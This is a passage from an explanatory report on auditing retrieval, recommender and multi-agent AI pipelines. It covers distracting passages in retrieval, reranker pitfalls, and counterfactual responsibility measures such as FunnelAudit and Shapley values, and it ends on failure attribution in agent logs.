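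In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm such passages do. They gave a language model a question and a passage that did not contain the answer, and told it to decline if the answer was missing. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answered anyway. Adding a strongly distracting passage to a prompt that already contained one with the answer cut accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points across seven models. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 73.9%, while a weakly distracting passage lowered it only to 80.1%.

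Reranking made the irrelevant passages near the top of the list more distracting on average. Amiraz and colleagues argue that an irrelevant passage ranks high when the retriever and the reranker both wrongly score it as relevant, and that such a passage is likely to mislead the language model too. A stronger reranker can therefore move more relevant passages to the top while the irrelevant ones that remain there become more distracting.

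A small share of misleading passages can cause most of the loss of accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) kept prompt length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors, which are passages on the right topic that don't contain the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B and prompts of 128,000 tokens (word pieces), the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss of accuracy on one dataset. If the loss were proportional to the share of hard distractors, that figure would be 10%.

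Their explanation rests on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the parts of its input. The weights add up to 1, so passages compete for them. In a long prompt, the right passage keeps roughly this fraction of the attention it would get without hard distractors:

1 / (1 + p × (r − 1)),

where p is the share of hard distractors and r is how many times more attention they draw than the other filler. If r is 55, the fraction is 16% when p is 0.1, 8% when p is 0.2, and 2% when every distractor is hard. Removing half of the hard distractors from the 20% case therefore recovers little. In the experiments, partial filtering helped mainly because it shortened the prompt, and removing hard distractors brought a large benefit only when almost none were left.

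Suppose ten misleading pages reach the language model, and an auditor removes one at a time. Each removal may change almost nothing, which would make all ten pages look harmless.

Stricter selection before the answer can still help. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) kept the questions and evidence the same and varied only the distractors, which were either passages from other questions or invented passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer. Having a model assess the passages first improved the answers with both kinds. With distractors from other questions, assessment raised the share of real evidence among the selected documents from under half to about three quarters. The invented passages were harder to separate from the evidence.

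### Swapping the reranker

A reranker that raises relevance scores sometimes improves answers too, but not always, so relevance is an imperfect substitute for usefulness. In *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking* (2026), a new reranker raised the precision of the retrieved text from 0.75 to 0.87 and the correctness of the answers from 0.70 to 0.85. In *EncouRAGe* (2025), two rerankers raised retrieval scores on almost all of four datasets, but answers improved meaningfully on only two.

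A reranker can also fail at its own objective when its input changes. *SciRet* (2026) took a reranker trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches with labelled passages, and tested it on scientific papers. Reranking lowered the share of relevant passages among the top five from 60% to 40%. The reranker was worse at finding relevant text than the stage before it, so the fault was not a mismatch between relevance and usefulness.

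An average can hide the fact that a repair helps some questions and harms others. *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?* (Du, 2026) compared BM25, a standard word-matching method, with a trained reranker applied to the same candidates. Four language models used the selected text to judge whether claims were true. The reranker's average gain was at most 4.0 points across the six main settings, and in four of the six it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

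In that best setting, Du's figures imply that the reranker raised accuracy by about 13 points on claims the evidence supports and lowered it by about 5 points on claims the evidence refutes. Du did not design the study to confirm this split, so it needs another test. The difference would still matter to a fact-checking service, which may be worse off with a system that is better at confirming true claims but worse at rejecting false ones.

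Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, report the sharpest conflict between relevance and answer quality. Their method, information gain pruning, scores each passage by how much it reduces the generator's uncertainty about each next word, and discards passages that score below a threshold. They changed only this stage and tested it on 2,724 questions. They measured relevance with a score that gives more credit for relevant passages near the top, and answer quality by word overlap with a correct answer.

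| Selection method | Relevance, one passage | Answer quality, one passage | Relevance, up to five | Answer quality, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| Relevance reranker | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Information gain pruning | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

The method with the lowest relevance gave the best answers because it used a threshold to discard passages. When Song and colleagues used the same score only to pick the best passage, without discarding any, answer quality on this dataset was 0.185, below the 0.203 of the relevance reranker in the same comparison. With the threshold, prompts with at most one passage shrank to about half their usual length, so many questions must have reached the generator with no passage at all. A relevance score counts a missing passage as a failure, although giving the generator no passage can be better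 than giving it a misleading one.

The mismatch in this pipeline therefore comes at least as much from the cutoff as from the ranking. An instruction to pass on the best five passages makes the system use five even when four are harmful. The cutoff also explains why the relevance reranker did not improve answers in the five-passage test. There were only five candidates, so the reranker could change their order but not which ones were selected.

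Song and colleagues acknowledge that their score is flawed too, because a confidently written false passage can also reduce uncertainty. Another option is to train a reranker directly on how useful passages are to the generator, but the best such version in *LURE-RAG* (2026) improved results by no more than 3%.

### Scoring the retriever and the generator separately

An auditor who measures only final answers can't tell a retrieval failure from a reading failure. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends scoring the two stages separately and recording whether the right text reached the final prompt. That last check is necessary because the code that packs passages into the prompt can drop one that the retriever found.

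Many products have no record of the right passage. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that doesn't need one. Retrieved text is sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A language model applied this definition correctly to 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had labelled.

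Combining this label with the correctness of the answer gives four cases:

| | Text sufficient | Text insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer correct** | Both stages probably worked | The model guessed or already knew, which hides a retrieval failure |
| **Answer wrong** | The model misused the text, or the text was wrong | Retrieval failed, and the model should have declined to answer |

The top right case is common. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the retrieved text was insufficient. Some of these questions had only two possible answers, and for others the text filled a gap in what the model already knew. An auditor who counted only wrong answers would miss many of the retriever's failures.

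Retrieval also reduced how often models declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without it and 19% with it. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the four cases apply to any generator.

Text can be sufficient to answer a question without being true. If the bank's old page gives last year's fee for card payments, the page is sufficient, but an assistant that reads it correctly will give the wrong answer. Neither the retriever nor the generator has failed at its task. The fault is in the page, or in whatever rule should have excluded it.

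### Do rankers prefer machine-written text?

A relevance objective can also give a retriever preferences that nobody intended. Several researchers have found that retrievers rank text written by language models above human text with the same meaning. In Huang, Bi and colleagues' *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured machine-written passages on nearly all of 14 datasets, while eight other retrievers had mixed preferences.

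To find the cause, Huang and colleagues took three models that had not learned from relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO. All three shifted towards machine-written text. On a scale from −1 (only machine-written text at the top) to 1 (only human text), one model's score on MS MARCO fell from 0.38 to −0.05. The label-trained retrievers still preferred machine-written passages after the researchers lengthened those passages, which had tended to be shorter.

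Xion and Nejdl (2026) independently reached much the same conclusion in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. Contriever, one of the retrievers they tested, preferred human-written text on two datasets before training on MS MARCO and machine-written text afterwards. But the same training weakened another model's existing strong preference for machine-written text on one dataset.

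There is therefore good evidence that training on relevance labels can create this preference, but it is less clear why. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) proposed that retrievers overrate predictable text, which language models tend to write. Huang and colleagues found that passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable than the rest, so a retriever could learn to use predictability as a shortcut. But across 57.6 million pairs of questions and documents, the correlation between predictability and retrieval score was no stronger than 0.033, and Xion and Nejdl's test of the explanation gave results close to chance.

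The preference for machine-written text doesn't clearly extend to later stages. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026), generators seemed to do better with machine-written versions of documents, but the difference disappeared after controlling for how often each version kept the answer. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong bias towards machine-written text in the language model it tested as a judge of relevance. An auditor who finds machine-written text displacing the work of human authors should start with the retriever and its training labels. Whether the displacement is a problem depends on the system objective, since a clear rewrite may serve readers well while taking traffic from the person who wrote the original.

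### The value of a repair is not the cause of a fault

Replacing a stage with a better one measures how much the pipeline's output improves, but it doesn't show that the original stage caused the errors. If the detector lists an object that isn't in the image and the language model writes some captions that mention it, a perfect reranker can still choose a caption that leaves the object out. Replacing the reranker then improves the output, even though the error began with the detector. Repairing a late stage can make up for many earlier faults, so the gain doesn't measure how much of the error that stage caused.

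The bank's staff could give the 14-month-old page directly to the language model. A correct answer would show that the model can use the page. But this repair bypasses the search, the compliance rule and the reranker at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. To find out, the bank has to replay the customer's request with individual stages switched off.

Repairing a stage with human workers can also change its objective without anyone noticing. The crowdworkers who replaced the caption reranker chose the captions they thought fitted best. That criterion is close to the objective of the whole system, but it is not necessarily the one the reranker had learned. The 27% gain may come partly from better performance at the old objective and partly from a switch to a better one.

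The bank could separate these by testing two repairs to its reranker. One would supply the five pages that customers actually click most, and the other would supply the five that best answer the question. If only the second improves the answers, a more accurate click model won't help, and the bank needs a different label.

Perfect repairs also overstate what engineers can achieve. Nushi and colleagues suggest using only some of the human corrections, to simulate a component that is improved but still flawed. Even a realistic simulation can mislead engineers about priorities, as it did in Google's fairness tests.

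All the repairs to the captioner cost at most $1,850 for 1,000 photographs. Checking the language model's captions took $900 of that, the detector $450, and the reranker and the final ratings $250 each. The method needs components whose inputs and outputs people can understand and correct, so it would not work on the internal vectors of a model like OneRec. It also needs access to the running stages, which outsiders rarely have.

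The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of stages. Three components can be repaired in seven combinations and the bank's six stages in 63, and each combination needs its own rerun and ratings. The bank can instead repair each stage alone and then all six together, which takes only seven tests. If the gain from repairing all six is far from the sum of the individual gains, the bank can then test pairs, starting with adjacent stages whose inputs and outputs depend most on each other.

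## Replaying one decision with parts switched off

Component replacement shows how much a repair improves results over many requests, but the bank customer who got the wrong fee is complaining about one answer. The bank can investigate that answer by replay, which means rerunning the recorded request with a stated change and recomputing every later stage the change affects.

The simplest replay is a leave-one-out test, which switches off one stage and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the missing page came third in the search results, but customers seldom click on it, so the reranker would have left it out anyway. Switching off the 12-month rule alone then changes nothing. Bypassing only the reranker, so that the language model gets the first five pages in search order, doesn't help either, because the rule has already dropped the page. Making both changes together would give the customer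 the right fee, but testing one stage at a time doesn't show this.

In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) developed a method to search for such combinations. They tested it on recommenders, asking why one item appeared in, or was missing from, one user's list.

### Nine routes to one list

Many recommenders run several candidate generators side by side. Li and colleagues call each one a route, and their test system has nine, following a published design. One route returns popular items. ItemKNN looks for similar items, and UserKNN looks for similar users. BPR and NeuMF are trained models that predict what a user will like. Two more models, SimpleX and LightGCN, supply two routes each, one that scores the whole catalogue for the user ("U2I") and one that finds items related to those in the user's history ("I2I").

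Each route returns 200 items that are new to the user. The system then merges the nine lists in one of three ways:

| Merging rule | What it keeps | What happens when one route is off |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Everything that any route returned | Items that only this route found disappear |
| Weighted quotas | The top of each list, with about 200 places divided by weight | The other routes get more places |
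| Weighted rank fusion | The 200 items with the best combined positions | Scores change, and items can cross the cutoff |

With nine equal weights, the quota rule would give each route 22 places. With one route off, the other eight would get 25 each. Rank fusion gives each item the score

score = sum of wᵣ / (60 + rankᵣ),

with one term for every route r that returned the item, where wᵣ is the route's weight and rankᵣ is the item's position in its list. If all weights are 1, an item that one route puts first scores 1/61, or 0.0164. An item that three routes put in 100th place scores 3/160, or 0.0188, and beats it. Fusion therefore favours items that several routes agree on.

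A ranker called SASRec predicts a user's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones. It sorts the merged candidates, and the system shows the top ten. SASRec scores each item independently of the other candidates, so switching off a route can change which items it ranks but not their scores.

### What the auditor has to fix first

Two auditors can start from the same list and reach different verdicts because they tested different changes. Li and colleagues therefore have the auditor write down the terms of the audit in advance, in an "accountability contract".

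The contract first states the disputed event, that a certain item was or was not in the top ten for a certain request. It then lists the controls, the parts the auditor may change, and names an owner for each. In the tests, the controls were the nine routes and, in the quota system, also the quota rule. Public datasets don't show who runs each part, so Li and colleagues assigned the owners' roles themselves.

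Each control has exactly one permitted alternative. A route can be switched off, and the quota rule can be replaced with merging by union. If the replacement weren't specified, "without the quota rule" would be ambiguous, because there are many other ways to fill 200 places.

Finally, the contract specifies where recomputation starts. If an auditor switches off a route, the system has to merge the remaining lists again and rank the new candidates. Deleting the route's items from the old merged list would test a run that the product could never produce. The trained models and the rules keep their settings, and only their outputs change.

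Auditors can't find a part responsible if it isn't on the list of controls, however much it affected the result. A company that wrote its own contract could protect a stage by leaving it off the list. This is a good reason to let the reviewing body choose the controls, as Li and colleagues propose.

### When a control counts as responsible

The rule for judging the reruns comes from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is decisive, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter is decisive, yet it would be odd to say that no vote contributed to the victory. If five of the eleven switched sides, the candidate would still win 6–5, and each remaining supporter would be decisive.

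Applied to a recommender, a control is responsible if it becomes decisive after some other changes that leave the disputed outcome as it was. Let Y(W) be 1 if the item appears when the controls in the set W are in their alternative state, and 0 if it doesn't. Y(∅) is what actually happened. Control c is responsible if there is a set W, not containing c, for which

Y(W) = Y(∅) and Y(W ∪ {c}) ≠ Y(∅).

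If the smallest such set has k controls, the degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k).

A control that is decisive on its own has k = 0 and degree 1, and a leave-one-out test finds it. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, under which an action is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the 11–0 election, k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. If no set makes a control decisive, its degree is 0.

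In the bank's case, the compliance rule and the reranker each have degree 1/2, since each becomes decisive once the other is switched off. Degrees are not shares of responsibility, so they need not add up to 1. Each of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election has degree 1, for a total of 6.

### Why Mary Poppins was missing

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a MovieLens user whose top ten, produced by rank fusion, did not include *Mary Poppins*. Seven of the nine routes had returned the film, but SimpleX-I2I, the route under audit, had not.

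| Routes switched off | Film's place after fusion | Film's place in the ranker | In the top ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87th | 15th | No |
| SimpleX-I2I | 81st | 15th | No |
| UserKNN, BPR and LightGCN-I2I | Below 200th | – | No |
| All four | In the top 200 | 6th | Yes |

Switching off SimpleX-I2I alone moves the film up six places in the fusion, because some competing films lose points. The film was already well inside the top 200, so the final list doesn't change.

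UserKNN, BPR and LightGCN-I2I had all returned *Mary Poppins*. With those three off, the film loses much of its fusion score and falls below the cutoff, so it never reaches the ranker. Switching off SimpleX-I2I as well lowers the scores of competing films, which puts *Mary Poppins* back above the cutoff, and it then ranks sixth instead of 15th. Because SASRec's scores are fixed, at least nine of the 14 films originally ahead of it must have dropped out of the candidates.

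Making SimpleX-I2I decisive therefore takes a minimum of three other changes, which gives it a degree of responsibility of 1/4. A log of which routes returned the film would not have shown this influence, because SimpleX-I2I affected the film only by supporting the film's competitors.

This verdict has a weakness. In the actual run, the film passed the fusion cutoff but missed the list because SASRec ranked it 15th. In the run with three routes off, it missed the list because it fell below the cutoff. The outcome stayed the same, as the rule requires, but the reason for it changed. SimpleX-I2I is therefore decisive for the cutoff, which did not keep the film off the list in the actual run.

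Chockler and Halpern's full definition has a condition for this kind of problem, which requires the outcome to still occur when intermediate events are set back to what they really were. They explain it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Both throws count as causes if the analysis records only who threw, but only Suzy's counts if it also records whose rock hit the bottle.

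The bank's two stages have the same structure. The compliance rule dropped the page, and the reranker would have dropped it if the rule hadn't. If an audit records only which stages were on, each stage gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Recording where the page disappeared as well shows that the rule was responsible and the reranker was not.

FunnelAudit's only variables are the controls and the final outcome, so the extra condition never has any effect. To apply the condition to *Mary Poppins*, an auditor would switch off the three routes, put the film back among the candidates, and see where SASRec ranked it. If the film made the top ten, these reruns would no longer count as evidence against SimpleX-I2I. Halpern (2014) points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that an analysis can separate a real cause from a backup only if it includes something that differs between the two.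 For a pipeline, that means logging the stage at which each item was lost.

### Results from 258,809 cases

Li and colleagues applied the audit to film ratings from MovieLens, beauty products from Amazon and purchases from an online retailer. Every disputed item was one the user later rated highly, reviewed or bought. In about 95% of the 258,809 cases, the item was missing from the top ten. The researchers reran every combination of controls and, whenever a control was responsible in a case, recorded that case and control as a "responsible pair".

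Leave-one-out tests found only 0.36% to 7.45% of these pairs, depending on the dataset and the merging rule. Even a search that allowed up to two other changes found less than 40% in every setting, so *Mary Poppins*, with its three, is an ordinary case. These are the results for MovieLens:

| | Union | Quotas | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing items that some permitted change could bring in | 5.70% | 10.20% | 6.61% |
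| Responsible pairs found by leave-one-out tests | 1.15% | 6.73% | 4.27% |
| Average degree of responsible pairs | 0.182 | 0.266 | 0.234 |

Part of the gap arises because several routes can return the same item. Suppose the system merges by union and six routes returned an item in the top ten. Switching off other routes can only remove competitors, so the item stays until all six are off. Each of the six is then responsible with degree 1/6, and a leave-one-out test finds none of them. For any displayed item under the union rule, the degree is 1 divided by the number of routes that returned it, which an auditor could read from a log without rerunning anything. On MovieLens, pairs involving displayed items make up about half of all responsible pairs under that rule.

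Every displayed item has at least one responsible control, but this follows from logic and isn't an empirical finding. If an auditor switches off one route after another, the item must eventually disappear, and the route whose removal makes it disappear is decisive given that the earlier routes are already off.

People are more likely to complain about missing items, and for these the audit usually finds no responsible component. Between 89.80% and 97.56% of them stayed out of the top ten in every permitted combination. Switching off a route can remove an item's competitors, but it can't add an item that no route returned or raise an item's SASRec score. Li and colleagues present these results as covering only the listed controls. A company that told a complainant only that "the audit found no responsible component" would be leaving out that essential limit.

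The merging rule had a large effect on which routes were responsible. For items missing under both of two rules, Li and colleagues compared the sets of responsible routes using the Jaccard distance, the share of routes named under either rule that were not named under both. If one audit names routes A, B and C and the other names B, C and D, the distance is 50%. On MovieLens, changing from union to quotas added or removed the item in only 2.39% of cases, but the distance between the sets of responsible routes was 54%. Across all comparisons of missing items, the distance ranged from 21% to 54%. Two products could show users almost the same lists and still get quite different audit results, so an auditor can't assume that a verdict reached with a simplified merging rule holds for the product's actual rule.

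The quota rule was itself responsible in 19% to 35% of cases where the item appeared, and in 1% to 3% of cases where it didn't. For missing items, 11% to 14% of the responsible routes became decisive only when the quota rule was also changed, so an audit of the routes alone would have missed those combinations.

### Average credit and the single case

A common alternative is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses it to divide the error of a loan-loss forecast among three models. The effect of correcting one model depends on which others have already been corrected, so each model's share is its average effect over every possible order of correction.

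An auditor can switch on two routes in only two orders. Suppose both routes return the same item, and either alone is enough to get it into the list. Whichever route the auditor switches on first adds the item, and the second adds nothing. Each route therefore has an effect of 1 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of 1/2. A leave-one-out test would give both routes 0, because the item stays in the list when either one is removed.

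For a missing item, the average can be misleading. Suppose route A is the only one that returns a certain film, while route B returns ten films that the ranker prefers. With both on, the film is missing. Switching off B brings it into the list. Switching off A, or both, leaves it out. Li and colleagues score a run 1 if it has the same outcome as the actual one and 0 if it doesn't, which gives these changes:

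| Order of switching off | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 0 |
| B, then A | +1 | −1 |
| **Average** | **+½** | **−½** |

Li and colleagues compare the sizes of these values and ignore their signs, so A and B tie, even though B kept the film out and A was the only route that offered it. Under Chockler and Halpern's rule, B has a degree of responsibility of 1 and A has a degree of 0. A's score comes from a run in which B is already off and the film is already in the list, so that score can't explain why the film was missing.

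In the experiments, the controls' Shapley values for missing items correlated strongly with their degrees of responsibility (0.86 to 0.94). But among cases that had a responsible control, the control with the largest Shapley value was responsible in only 25% to 61%, compared with at least 96% for displayed items.

This comparison makes Shapley values look worse than they need to, because keeping their signs would solve most of the problem. A control is responsible if switching it off changes the outcome in at least one run where the outcome still matched the actual one, and a control can have a negative value only if such a run exists. For a missing item, the values add up to zero, because the item is absent both when every control is on and when every control is off. So unless all the values are zero, at least one is negative, and the control with the most negative value is always responsible.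 Signed values would still not identify every responsible control or the other changes that make each one decisive.

The sign of a Shapley value doesn't always help identify relevant inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that when people use these values to explain a model's prediction, an input that is irrelevant to the prediction can get a higher value than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives an example in which the sign doesn't show whether an input is relevant.

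Simpler methods are often good enough for measuring average performance. *Compositional RL* (2026) compared leave-one-out results with exact Shapley values for a group of four language models. The two tracked each other, though the leave-one-out figures were consistently lower because the remaining models made up for the missing one. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which scores retrieved passages, describes leave-one-out as a reasonable choice when computing power is limited. A company needs this kind of average to decide which route to drop from its product, but a user asking about one film does not.

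### The cost and limits of replay

FunnelAudit reruns each request under every combination of on-off controls. Nine controls give 512 combinations, and the quota system's ten give 1,024. Each additional control doubles the number, so 30 controls would need more than a billion runs per request.

Sampling can reduce the number of replays. With 128 randomly chosen sets of other changes for each control, Li and colleagues found 71% to 94% of the responsible pairs. But any one route in the union and fusion systems has only 256 possible sets, so 128 is a large sample, and these results don't show how well sampling would work with 30 controls. A control may still be responsible even if no effect appears in the sampled sets.

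On-off controls also leave out many settings that matter in real products because those settings can take a range of values. X's weight of 5 on replies could be 4 or 0, and the bank's limit of 12 months could be 15. The bank would learn more from finding that a limit two months longer would have kept the page than from switching off the rule. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) adapts the degree of responsibility to such settings by measuring how far each one has to move as well as how many have to change. Nobody has yet combined this with FunnelAudit's reruns.

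The test system always gives the same output for the same input, so Li and colleagues could check their work with a second, independently written program. It reproduced all 9,121,792 outcomes they compared. This is strong evidence that they calculated the reruns correctly, but it can't show that the rule measures the right thing. They built the system from public datasets, so the percentages also don't show how common these patterns are in commercial products.

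Exact replay is harder in a live product. Because scores are stored and models are updated frequently, an auditor needs a saved copy of everything that went into the request. Language models may also give different answers to the same prompt, so the bank would have to repeat each run several times and compare how often the answer is right. Du and Chen (2026) replay the actions of AI agents in *Audita* and warn that even running several replays at once can change the rounding of numbers enough to prevent an exact match.

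The most serious gap in the experiments is that the ranker, SASRec, was never one of the controls. It ran again after every change, and it was the stage that kept *Mary Poppins* out of the actual list. Li and colleagues note that an auditor could include a ranker by specifying an alternative for it, but the result could depend on which alternative the auditor chooses. If the alternative is to show films in fusion order, *Mary Poppins* is 87th and still missing, so the ranker is not decisive on its own. If the alternative is another trained model, the film might make the top ten, in which case SASRec would have degree 1.

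### Is this what a complainant means?

Someone who asks why a film was missing probably wants to know what stopped it from appearing. A truthful answer would say that the ranker placed it 15th and whether switching off any single route under audit would have changed that. "SimpleX-I2I was responsible to degree 1/4" would be a poor answer, because it depends on a version of the product with three routes missing, which the user never received.

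But there are good reasons not to rely on the but-for test alone. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river. If 50 kilograms is enough to kill the fish, each company can correctly say that the fish would have died without its share, so the test wrongly clears both. The owners of six routes that all recommended a harmful video could make the same defence. People's ordinary judgments seem to allow for this. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than a simple but-for model did.

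The rule treats both kinds of case alike, which is a problem. Each polluter's waste was actually in the river, whereas SimpleX-I2I became decisive only after the auditor created a new obstacle for the film. Halpern gives a more extreme example. Candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. The older definitions count B's two voters as causes of A's victory, because if eight of A's supporters had chosen C, A would have led C by only 9 votes to 8, and one of B's voters could then have forced a tie by switching to C.

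Halpern's 2015 definition avoids this by letting the auditor hold other things at their actual values but not change them. Under this definition, SimpleX-I2I is at most one of a group of four routes that together are a cause, rather than a cause by itself. This is easier to explain to a complainant: "Your film would have appeared if these four routes had all been off." Du and Chen use the stricter definition, under which each member of such a group still gets a degree of 1/4, but they first check whether each action's effect reached the outcome.

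A degree of 1/6 is useful to a regulator trying to stop a harmful video from appearing, because it warns that switching off one route won't be enough. Chockler and Halpern suggest a similar use in engineering, where low degrees show that a system can survive the failure of a component. The degree is a poor guide for dividing compensation, however. Chockler and Halpern note that American tort law often doesn't reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when there is another, and may let the victim recover the full amount from either. Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives, such as 1/2ᵏ, under which the degree falls faster as k grows.

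Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they knew or ought to have known. The team that runs SimpleX-I2I could hardly have foreseen its effect on *Mary Poppins* with three other routes switched off. A team that had seen its route push out the same kind of film in thousands of cases would be more to blame.

Under a further test, from Halpern's 2014 paper, a rerun counts only if its situation is at least as normal as the real one, where "normal" can mean frequent, morally right or in line with agreed rules. If a product always runs nine routes, running it without four of them is less normal, so the *Mary Poppins* reruns would not count. They would count if the company had promised users to stop using the data behind those four routes, because the run without them would then show what the user should have received.

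## Finding the faulty step in agent logs

FunnelAudit relies on a fixed list of parts and exactly repeatable runs, and agents usually have neither. An agent chooses each step based on the last result, so two runs of the same task can take different paths, and step 12 of one run may have no counterpart in the other. The steps also pass on free text, so one agent can make a guess that the next agent treats as fact.

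An early error may not show until the end. Suppose an online shop's agent has to compensate a customer for a late delivery, and at step 6 it opens an outdated policy. Over the next fifty steps it looks up orders, calculates percentages and issues a refund without making another mistake. The error shows only when a final check finds that the refund amount is wrong.

Failure attribution is the search for the component and step responsible for a failure. Most research on it concerns multi-agent systems, in which language-model agents with different roles, such as planner, web browser and checker, take turns. Each agent is a stage in the pipeline.

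### What counts as the faulty step

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A step in a failed run is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. With Z equal to 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, step t is decisive if

Z(actual run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

If several steps qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. In the shop example, step 6 is decisive if the agent would have refunded the right amount if it had opened the current policy.

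Under this definition, correcting a step also makes the later actions correct. Read literally, that means a harmless slip can count as decisive. Suppose the agent misspells a search at step 3, repeats it properly at step 4, and makes an unrelated fatal error at step 30. Correcting step 3 and everything after it would produce a success, so step 3 would be decisive. A stricter test is to correct only one step and let the same agent continue on its own. For their dataset, Who&When, Zhang and colleagues had three experts read the logs and judge which step was decisive, rather than running such a test.

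*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its benchmark, TraceElephant. The faulty step is the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable, taking into account whose job it was to catch errors. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a checker approves it two steps later. The first agent is at fault under the Who&When rule, because correcting the invention would have saved the run. The checker is at fault under the TraceElephant rule, because the system could still have recovered before the approval. Both answers are defensible, but accuracy on one benchmark can't be compared with accuracy on the other because the rules differ.

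People also disagree when they apply the same rule. The Who&When annotators spent 84 hours on 184 logs, about 27 minutes each, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. For TraceElephant, agreement between annotators was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, using a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both teams discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed on one answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead keeps the disagreement as information about the failure. That seems better for an audit, since when experts name two different steps in a log, both may be real faults.

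Like leave-one-out tests, the strict test fails to identify a decisive step if either of two faults would have ruined the run by itself.

### Asking a model to read the log

The Who&When logs come from 127 systems that failed to answer questions requiring web searches and other tools. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

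Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o as a judge. It could read the whole log at once. It could read step by step and stop at the first step it considered a mistake. Or it could decide which half of the log contained the mistake, then divide that half again, until one step was left. These are the results when the judge did not know the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One |
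|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the short logs, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the faulty step. On the longest logs, with more than about 90 steps, they almost never found it. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, probably because the judge could compare how all the agents behaved.

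The judges were more useful in aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each method named the web-browsing agent most often, as did the human annotators. A team deciding which agent to improve could use that result even though many individual verdicts were wrong.

Newer models do better with the same method. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, reading step by step, found the faulty step in 32% of the short logs and 17% of the Magentic-One logs. These rates are about twice GPT-4o's, though differences in set-up may explain some of the gain.

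*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, which had the highest step accuracy in a comparison of eleven methods on Who&When. EMFA starts at the wrong final answer and traces back through the steps that supplied information for it, marking where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an action without progress. Each search yields at most two candidate steps, and a language model then picks the one whose correction it predicts would have made the run succeed. Liao and colleagues call this last stage counterfactual verification, but it doesn't include rerunning the system to test the prediction.

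With GPT-4o, EMFA found the right step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the long Magentic-One logs. It named the right agent in 66.7% and 74.1%, respectively. The gain over GPT-4o's first results is large, but the order of the leading methods is uncertain. EMFA leads the next-best method on the Magentic-One logs by only 3.45 percentage points, or two of the 58 logs, and some of the rivals' figures come from their own papers instead of a rerun under the same conditions. EMFA also did worse with three newer models than with GPT-4o, perhaps because its prompts suit GPT-4o.

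### What the log leaves out

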